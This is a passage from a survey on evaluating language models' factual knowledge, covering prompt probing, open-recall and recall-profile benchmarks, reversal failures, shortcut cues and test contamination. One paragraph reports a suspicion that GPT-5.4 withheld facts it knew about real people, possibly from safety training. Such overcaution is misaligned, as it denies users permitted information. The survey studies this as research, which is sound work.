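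Zhong and colleagues split the facts into those they could predict from the training facts alone and those they couldn't. Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 wouldn't give the trained model's knowledge, because the model may have stored some of the facts that patterns in the training facts also predict. The table compares four kinds of prompt on the two groups. The second row uses the best single prompts that Jiang and colleagues found. AutoPrompt, an earlier method by Shin and colleagues, searches for strings of words that need not make sense.

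| Prompts | Predictable facts | Other facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Best single prompts | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the handwritten prompts on the predictable facts but only 2.4 on the others. One of its prompts contains the words "explorers voting municipal" and makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the dataset. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on the other facts, which is better evidence that BERT had stored more than the handwritten prompts brought out. Zhong and colleagues warn, however, that some of these facts may also follow patterns they didn't detect.

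The improvement from 31.1% to 39.6% also looks smaller when common answers count for less. Jiang and colleagues calculated a second score that gives each distinct answer equal weight, however many items share it. The weighted mix of prompts raised this score from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half the gain on the ordinary score.

Prompts in plain English can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found that changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of people whom BERT called a bishop from 9.5% to 50.9%. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT correctly answered 40.3% of the items about where people worked when the prompt was "x was born in y", and 11.0% when it was "x used to work in y". The first prompt is about the wrong fact, but it scores higher because the places that BERT tends to give after "was born in"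 happen to be common answers in LAMA.

Cao and colleagues then built a dataset with the same relations as LAMA, in which every correct answer to a relation was equally common. BERT-large still kept repeating a few answers. Its top five for each relation made up 52% of its responses on average, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of the items. With the handwritten prompts, it scored 16.5%, compared with 30.4% on LAMA. Guessing probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since the new dataset contains more rare answers, which BERT may have learned less about.

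A paraphrase can also score better for a good reason, such as being closer to the sentences the model learned the fact from. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) considers both explanations possible and advises evaluators to account for the distribution of answers. The lower-bound argument is strongest when nobody has tuned the prompts to the answers and no answer is common enough to be a good guess.

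### Which facts to ask about

Even a well-worded benchmark tests only the knowledge that its designers thought to ask about. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) relates this limit to "availability", the term that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used for people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) points out that a model can look nearly perfect on a fixed set of questions while large areas of its knowledge go unmeasured.

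One alternative is to ask a model for everything it knows about a subject, then about the names in its answer, and so on. *GPTKB v1.5* collected 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 this way, far too many to check one by one. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) turned open requests into a benchmark, BeQu, with a fixed set of subjects and documents to check the answers against.

Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 titles at random from Wikipedia, leaving out very short articles and subjects with fewer than ten statements in Wikidata. They prompted the model to list all the facts it knows about a subject as triples, or to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A language model then extracted an average of 110 reference facts per subject from these sources. Precision is the share of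 the tested model's statements that the documents support. Recall is the share of the reference facts that its statements cover. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is low if either is low.

In a preliminary run, one subject was a building called the Donald L. Conner House. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, address and year of construction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made only five statements and left out all three facts, which lowers recall. GPT-5.4 named an architect and a town that conflicted with the reference, which lowers precision.

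For the main comparison, Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models on 500 of the subjects. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with a precision of 64.0%. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, had the highest precision, 92.8%, but a recall of only 8.9%. Gemini 3 Flash had the higher F1 score of the two, 0.45 compared with 0.16, but someone who cares mainly about avoiding false statements would rank GPT-5 Nano higher.

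A model with a recall of 35% may know more of the reference facts than it lists. The prompt suggests that 5 or 10 facts may be enough for a little-known subject, and a list that short can hardly cover 110 reference facts, even though one statement can cover several. But the suggested numbers aren't the only limit on recall. When Giordano and Razniewski raised them from a lower setting, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4% and then levelled off.

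The reference documents are also incomplete. In a check on 100 subjects, 20 web documents contained on average 41% of the information found in 200 documents. The judge, another language model, may therefore find no support for a true statement, which lowers the tested model's precision. The judge agreed with human raters on 80% of a sample of 200 decisions and accepted 91.5% of facts taken directly from Wikipedia. Giordano and Razniewski argue that the rankings are robust because every model is checked against the same documents. That is reasonable for large differences, but the differences between many neighbouring models were not statistically significant, and a judge that insists on near-exact wording could favour some models' style.

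### What a model volunteers

BeQu scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the model. Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a request before answering. Giordano and Razniewski found that going from low to high effort raised Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and lowered its precision from 85.3% to 76.9%. The model returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort, and the number of statements per subject rose from 11 to 23. The extra effort can't have added to the facts the model had stored, so the low-effort run left out much that it could produce. The effort setting made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose F1 scores changed by at most 0.03.

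The format of the request also affects the scores. With its reasoning off, GPT-5.4 had 70.9% precision and about 25% recall on the standard prompt. When it had to use a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages, its precision rose to 83.9% and its recall fell to 11.7%. In another format, the evaluator first asks which relations apply to a subject and then asks about each one separately. This raised the F1 of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 0.114 to 0.198 but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.366 to 0.296. Using the same prompt for every model may therefore give some of them an advantage.

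In a separate test with 100 subjects from each of ten fields, GPT-5.4 did worst on people, with a recall of 13.5%. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other field. If each person counts equally, its recall on the other 68 was about 20% (13.5/0.68), close to its overall recall for artifacts and places. The empty lists therefore account for much of the gap.

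Giordano and Razniewski suspect that GPT-5.4 knew something about these people but deliberately abstained, possibly as a side effect of safety training. The evidence is only suggestive. The prompt asks for an empty list when the model doesn't know the subject, and two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, also did worst on people. GPT-5.4 was the most cautious of the three when asked about 100 invented subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait". It made up facts about 22 of them, compared with 43 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91 for Llama 4 Scout. That caution could explain why it held back on real people it knew something about, but it would also lead it to return an empty list for people it didn't recognise. Direct questions about the same 32 people would help distinguish these explanations, though a model that withholds what it knows will score low on those too.

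## Deciding when a fact counts as known

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT-large on each fact using several wordings. The model got more than twice as many facts right in at least one wording as it did in every wording. To count the facts it knew, an evaluator has to define knowledge partly by how many wordings of a fact the model must get right.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses an "at least one" rule to decide whether a model has stored a fact and an "every" rule to decide whether it knows the fact. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but can't recall. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases. A larger model or more training data might fix the first problem, while the second needs the model to be taught to use what it has already stored.

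### From grades to a verdict

One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Calderon and colleagues test the fact with six items:

- Two context tasks give the model the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about the bassist.
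- Two direct questions ask for the bassist without the article, in different wordings.
- Two reversed questions name Paterson and ask for the band, again in different wordings.

The model answers each item eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and another language model marks the answers. The grade of an item q is

g(q) = c/(c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and partly correct answers count toward neither. A model that declined seven times and was right once would therefore get a grade of 1, but Calderon and colleagues report that such answers were rare and that other ways of handling them hardly changed the results.

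A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one context task, and as known if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. Suppose a model's grades are 0.9 and 0.8 on the context tasks, 0.75 and 0.6 on the direct questions, and 0.3 and 0.2 on the reversed ones. The verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | Grade to compare with 0.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one context task | 0.9 (the higher) | Encoded |
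| A single direct question | 0.75 or 0.6 | Known |
| Average of the four questions | 0.46 | Not known |
| Every question | 0.2 (the lowest) | Not known |

Calderon and colleagues are lenient about storage because reproducing a fact in one helpful context shows that the model has it. They are strict about knowledge because someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is asked. The strict rule also covers a small part of the coherence that Fierro and colleagues take from Sartwell's definition, because if Paterson helped to form Love and Money, then the band's founders included him. Other definitions are possible, such as counting how often a model ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

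Using a lenient rule to count facts as encoded and a strict rule to count them as known creates a gap between the two, even when the questions are no harder than the context tasks. If a model had an 80% chance of passing any item, whatever its type and however the model did on the others, 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts would count as encoded (at least one of two context tasks passed), but only 0.8⁴ = 41% would count as known (all four questions passed). Real results are less extreme, because a model that passes one item about a fact is more likely to pass the rest, but the rules still account for some of the gap.

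### Five knowledge profiles

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts with ten items for each: the six above and multiple-choice versions of the four questions. They ran 13 models with and without thinking, meaning that the models wrote intermediate text before the answer. OpenAI and Google trained GPT-5 and Gemini 3 to do this, while the researchers prompted models such as GPT-4.1 to reason step by step. They always ran the context tasks without thinking, to make it harder for a model to work out a fact it hadn't stored.

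Each fact then falls into one of five knowledge profiles for each model. The table gives the shares for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 0.9% |
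| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

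The choice of rule can also change which model scores higher. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had encoded almost the same share of the facts. GPT-4.1 knew more of them without thinking (66.1% compared with 61.8%), but GPT-5 leads if facts known only with thinking also count (84.1% compared with 76.7%).

Much of the recall problem appears only when the test includes reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but it passed all four questions on only about 65% (61.6/95.3). Dropping the reversed questions would remove about half of its failures. The threshold matters less. When Calderon and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to as much as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and there were still more than 10% that they knew only with thinking.

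Calderon and colleagues also compared results between the two wordings of each question and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. This shows that neither wording was harder overall, but a model that passes one may still fail the other, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others, as Faghih and colleagues found.

Gemini 3 Pro's difficulty with rare facts was mainly in recalling them. It had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. When answering without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

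### Learning a fact without learning to recall it

A model might fail some questions about a fact because it learned the fact only weakly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by controlling what small models learned. They trained one model on invented capitals in five formats, including statements and questions with answers, and another on the same capitals in statements only. They then trained both models identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as "The capital of X is Y".

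Both models could complete that sentence for more than 99% of the new capitals that Jang and colleagues tested. They then tried the prompt "- Capital of X:", a format that neither model had seen. The model trained on five formats gave the right capital 97.7% of the time, and the other model never did. Adding an adjustment to that model's internal state just before the answer raised its score to 92.1%. The adjustment was the same for every country, so it can't have supplied the individual capitals, and the model must have stored them already.

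Further training can also make facts harder to recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, a model's score on open trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts barely changed.

### Reversed questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when a new prompt gave the description, but produced the right description 0.1% of the time when the prompt gave the name. On other facts, learned with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in reverse.

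Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it got 79% right. When they then asked for the celebrity child of each parent it had named correctly, it got only 33% right. The 33% figure uses a lenient rule that required at least one right answer in ten tries. They also give a figure of 28%, which appears to be an average over single tries.

The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 on WikiProfile. Without thinking, it recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74.0% when they were reversed. Thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice items, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse.

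In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Lin, Fu and colleagues report results that suggest another explanation. They trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on similar invented facts. When the model had learned a fact with the name first, it produced the name from the description only 2.2% of the time, but it picked the right name from four options 70.3% of the time. It could have done this by recalling what it had learned about each person named, going from name to description, the direction it was trained in.

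If so, the options shouldn't help with facts the model learned with the description before the name, because it can't get from those names to the descriptions. Consistent with this, the model gave the right name 91.0% of the time without options but picked it from four options only 27.8% of the time, close to chance. When Lin and colleagues told models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts the models wrote began with a name.

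The same strategy would work on WikiProfile's reversed multiple-choice items. A model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can recall its bassist in the order the article gives, so a right choice doesn't show that it has stored the fact in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that models trained with methods that improve reversed recall store the two directions as separate entries. If that is also true of GPT-5, it fails some reversed questions because it hasn't stored the fact in the direction they require. Either way, such failures aren't inevitable. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the training data raised a small model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

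### What the context gives away

WikiProfile's context tasks supply about 100 words of the article, which may help a model guess a fact it never stored. For example, the text about the band Love and Money gives its city, its musical style and the other members' names, which narrow down who the bassist could be.

Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro select answers and check whether the context pointed to exactly one answer and whether common sense would be enough to find it. They told it to avoid cases like "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ___". Only 12,031 of 33,709 candidates passed the checks. These checks don't measure how often models would guess the answers, but a test on invented facts in the same format could. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on only 14.3% of the facts, which is somewhat reassuring because even a small model should be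 able to copy an answer that the context gives away. A larger model might still guess better from the same clues.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how much a hint alone can help a model answer correctly. They gave models the first token of the right answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on longer answers, depending on the model. But someone who hears that the name of the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. So they also gave each model a wrong start, such as "L" for London, that fit the type of answer and that the model had considered about as likely as the right one.

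Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of the questions after the right start and on 78% after the wrong one, so following a hint isn't evidence of knowledge. Its confidence was somewhat more informative, as the model continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 66.7% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. The other three models did so on 60% to 65%. Sok and colleagues take this as a sign that models often recognise a right start they didn't produce. It also suggests that success after a hint depends on both stored knowledge and help from the hint. The same may be true of the context tasks, in which case 95–98% is too high an estimate of what the strongest models have stored.

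### Recalling a fact or working it out

When a model gets a fact right only after thinking, it may have recalled the fact or worked it out from others. It may also have given more varied answers, a few of which happened to be right. Calderon and colleagues rule out variety as the main explanation for models trained to think, because these models also became more consistent, giving the right answer in more of their eight tries. The larger Gemma 3 models, which thought only because the prompt told them to, became less consistent.

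Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model didn't know directly, but less than 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. This gap would be expected if thinking helps recall, since a model can't recall what it never encoded. Calderon and colleagues concede that inference could produce a similar pattern, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They favour recall because each fact is a single step that requires no chain of reasoning.

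Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning helps, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They took up to 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one was right. By this measure, reasoning helped every model and in some cases nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score. Multi-step questions gained no more than simple ones, although few of the questions were multi-step.

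Counting a fact as known if the model gets it right at least once in 100 tries is very lenient. A model that guesses at random among 20 answers would pass 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). But reasoning also improved accuracy on single answers, and two further experiments suggest why.

In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match the original length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another dataset. The filler contained no facts, so the extra computation must have helped by itself. But the extra computation didn't account for the full benefit of reasoning, and very long filler made the results worse.

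In the other experiment, they listed the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and showed the model the list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it saw its own list of the first nine. This also shows how hard it is to separate recall from inference, because going through the kings in order can help the model both remember the tenth and work out who he was.

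Related facts in a model's reasoning help less when some of them are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

How developers train a model to think and answer also affects what it can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concludes that by default they don't reason in the way that best helps recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) improved models' recall when answering without thinking first, by rewarding correct answers to factual questions. On one dataset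 of facts that weren't in the training questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from about 30% to 46%.

After this training, the models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions that the original model had got wrong in all 128 tries. A few of these answers may be lucky guesses, but Yang and colleagues think the original model already stored some of the facts. Even 128 failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't store a fact.

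### How typical Wikipedia facts are

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers probably give it priority in training, so even small models would have stored some of the facts. They warn that their results may not apply to other sources. Under the strict four-question rule, 45.1% of the WikiProfile facts counted as known for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. In the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, it scored 20.6% on SimpleQA-Verified, where one right answer to one question was enough. SimpleQA-Verified has no context tasks, so the lower score could reflect missing facts, poor recall or both.

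The final quality check may also have raised the WikiProfile scores slightly. Calderon and colleagues manually reviewed the 237 facts for which four strong models all failed the same item, and removed 43 as faulty. This kind of review removes bad items that lower scores but can't catch items that are too easy to guess, because the models get those right.

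## Passing a test without the capability it is meant to measure

Suppose the longest option is the right one in 60% of the items in a geography test. A program that always picks the longest option will score 60% without containing any geographical facts. A model that learns from examples tends to pick up any feature that correlates with the right answers, even when nobody intends it to, because training rewards right answers however the model arrives at them.

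Researchers have studied such shortcuts closely in natural language inference. In this task, the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by understanding the grammar, but also by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

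McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words works in MultiNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of the pairs it applies to and the wrong one for 261, so it is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning another shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction. That leaves at most 128 pairs from which it could learn that word order matters.

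### Cues left by question writers

Many shortcuts come from the habits of the people who write the items. For SNLI, an inference dataset, crowd workers read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote three hypotheses that were definitely true, possibly true and definitely false, respectively. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without a premise to infer from, the classifier should have done little better than always giving the most common label, which scores 34.3%, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

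The workers had found quick ways to write sentences. To make one false, they often added a word like "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To make one true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". To make one neutral, they added details, which made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors". Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts.

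*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues trained models on the hypothesis alone, without the premise, and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that sentences written by language models also contain artifacts that hint at the label. Classifiers trained on one language model's items worked better on other models' items than on the human-written SNLI dataset, which suggests that the models share some writing habits.

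To find out whether inference models relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three inference models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models depend heavily on the cues. The gap probably overstates that dependence, because an item with an obvious cue can also require only a simple inference. For example, the word "animal" is a cue for entailment, but a sentence about dogs does entail that there are animals.

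Deleting items that contain cues can create new cues. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain only in neutral and entailed sentences, and a model can learn to rule out contradiction whenever the word appears. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels.

### When word overlap misleads

McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS, in which the shortcut and the capability often give different answers. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", though all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. One is to accept any unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The other is to accept any complete clause of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist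 slept, the actor ran". They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the examples.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test, but it and three other models trained on MultiNLI almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. On the examples where that answer was wrong, the models mostly scored below 10%. A model that was only guessing would score about 50%, so these models must have been following some cue that led them to the wrong answer.

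HANS was harder than MultiNLI for people, but general difficulty can't explain why the models' failures were almost all on examples where the right answer was not "entailment". Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, but their HANS scores were about the same whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists scored 97% on HANS.

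### Answer options that give the answer away

In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options can differ from the right one in ways that have nothing to do with the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone.

| Benchmark | Guessing at random | Options only |
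|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, which lowered the score from random guessing but made the options easier to tell apart. TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, used to have four options, and a model could score well by picking the odd one out. TruthfulQA later reduced the options to two, but other cues to the right answer remained.

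Filtering items with a weak check can also fail. Other researchers selected GoldenSwag from HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier's score rose from 87% on HellaSwag to 93% on GoldenSwag.

These scores show that the cues exist, but not that any tested model uses them. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% of MMLU-Pro right from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 larger models the options without the question and told them to use any strategy. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question, so the options can't account for their whole score. On SuperGPQA,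 a set of graduate-level questions, a few models answering without reasoning, such as GPT-5 Mini, did about as well without the question as with it.

Balepur and colleagues then read some of the reasoning that models wrote before choosing an answer. One model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, which is a shortcut. Others ruled out false options, such as one in which spiders eat grass, or guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, when models guessed the question and then chose correctly, their guess had the same meaning as the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose wrongly. Working out the question from the options takes some knowledge of the subject, so a right answer without the question isn't always a shortcut. This evidence is limited because written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen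 some of the questions in training.

Changing one answer option can reveal the cue a model uses to choose. In one ARC question, the test-taker must pick the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction, which releases heat, from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. This shows only how Gemini chose without the question, and it may well have used chemistry when the question was included.

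### Asking for the answer without the options

An evaluator can also ask multiple-choice questions without showing the options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models this way on 2,576 medical questions, using another language model to compare the free answers with the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each model lost roughly 24 to 40 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options rather than medical knowledge.

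Guessing accounts for 12 points of the 31-point drop, because a model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest would score 0.509 + 0.491/4 = 63.2%. The other 19 points could come from ruling out options, recognising the right one or exploiting cues, but also from questions that can't be answered without the options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a certain milk tooth. The drop therefore overstates how much the options helped on questions that can be answered without them.

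Chandak and colleagues had people check that each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer. The check removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics. On the remaining questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, accuracy dropped by more than 20% when models had to write their own answers. The best model scored 60%, and the models' ranking changed.

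Chandak and colleagues recommend replacing multiple choice with "answer matching", in which a language model compares each free-form answer with a reference answer. They tested it on competition mathematics problems, where software can check answers exactly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with the software. The multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because it gave the tested model credit for problems it couldn't solve without options. This comparison assumes that the test is meant to measure whether a model can produce an answer. If it is meant to measure whether a model can recognise the right answer, the multiple-choice score could be the better measure. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers.

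Answer options tend to help weaker models more than stronger ones. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), multiple-choice scores on news questions exceeded free-answer scores by 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 21.3 for the weaker GPT-4o mini. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, and the larger one led by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 without. A weaker model has more questions to guess on, so a multiple-choice test can understate how far it is behind a stronger one.

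### Test items in the training data

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found unusually direct evidence of it in base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Evaluators normally give a base model a few solved examples and a test question, then cut off its output after the answer. This study let four models keep writing.

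ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write the next test items in order, with their answers, and reproduced the typo "examble". None of this text was in its input. An item counted as leaked only if the whole question, any options and the reference answer matched. By this rule, ERNIE recited 96.3% of HumanEval (programming problems), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

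*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. Its GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The adjusted score can understate ERNIE's ability, because it removes credit for leaked items that ERNIE could have solved without having seen them. ERNIE recited 80.1% of the GSM8K items, so the 17.2% comes entirely from the other 19.9%. Its accuracy on those is 17.2/19.9, or about 86%, compared with about 92% on the recited items. Either ERNIE can solve most GSM8K problems, or it had also seen many of those it didn't recite.

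Models that carry out tasks on a computer can also show signs of having seen a test. A task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden test checks the range of each voice. The instructions don't mention any ranges, but when the evaluators asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it stated all four. In ordinary attempts, an automatic judge found signs of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for this model and in 1 of 63 for its predecessor. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicates an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, who had edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. The model kept applying the old rule, which suggests that it relied on memory, just as wrong answers on HANS suggest that a model relies on word overlap.

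Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test items, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that rewritten versions and closely related material can still lead a model to the answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) deliberately added a mathematics test to the training data of small models. Even a single copy reduced the models' error in predicting the test's text to below a level that the paper treats as irreducible. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

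Outsiders usually can't search the training data. They can check whether a model predicts a test's text suspiciously well, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that such signals can be weak and that small changes in wording can alter the result. They can also hide part of an item and ask the model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hides one of the wrong options, which the question and the right answer don't determine. The paper suggests that models may be able to guess some of these options even in newly written problems, because the options follow a pattern. Evaluators therefore need to compare the model's success rate with its rate on new items.

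Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the question and showed models only the answer options. The models reconstructed between 9.3% and 26.8% of the questions, according to a judge that checked for the same content. On average, the accepted reconstructions contained only 18.5% of the original's words, with rare words given more weight, so many may be inferences like those Balepur and colleagues found. The models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. This suggests familiarity adds only a little to the score, although a model may have seen questions it couldn't reconstruct.

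### Controls for a probe dataset

Each of the usual controls rules out a particular explanation of a good score.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
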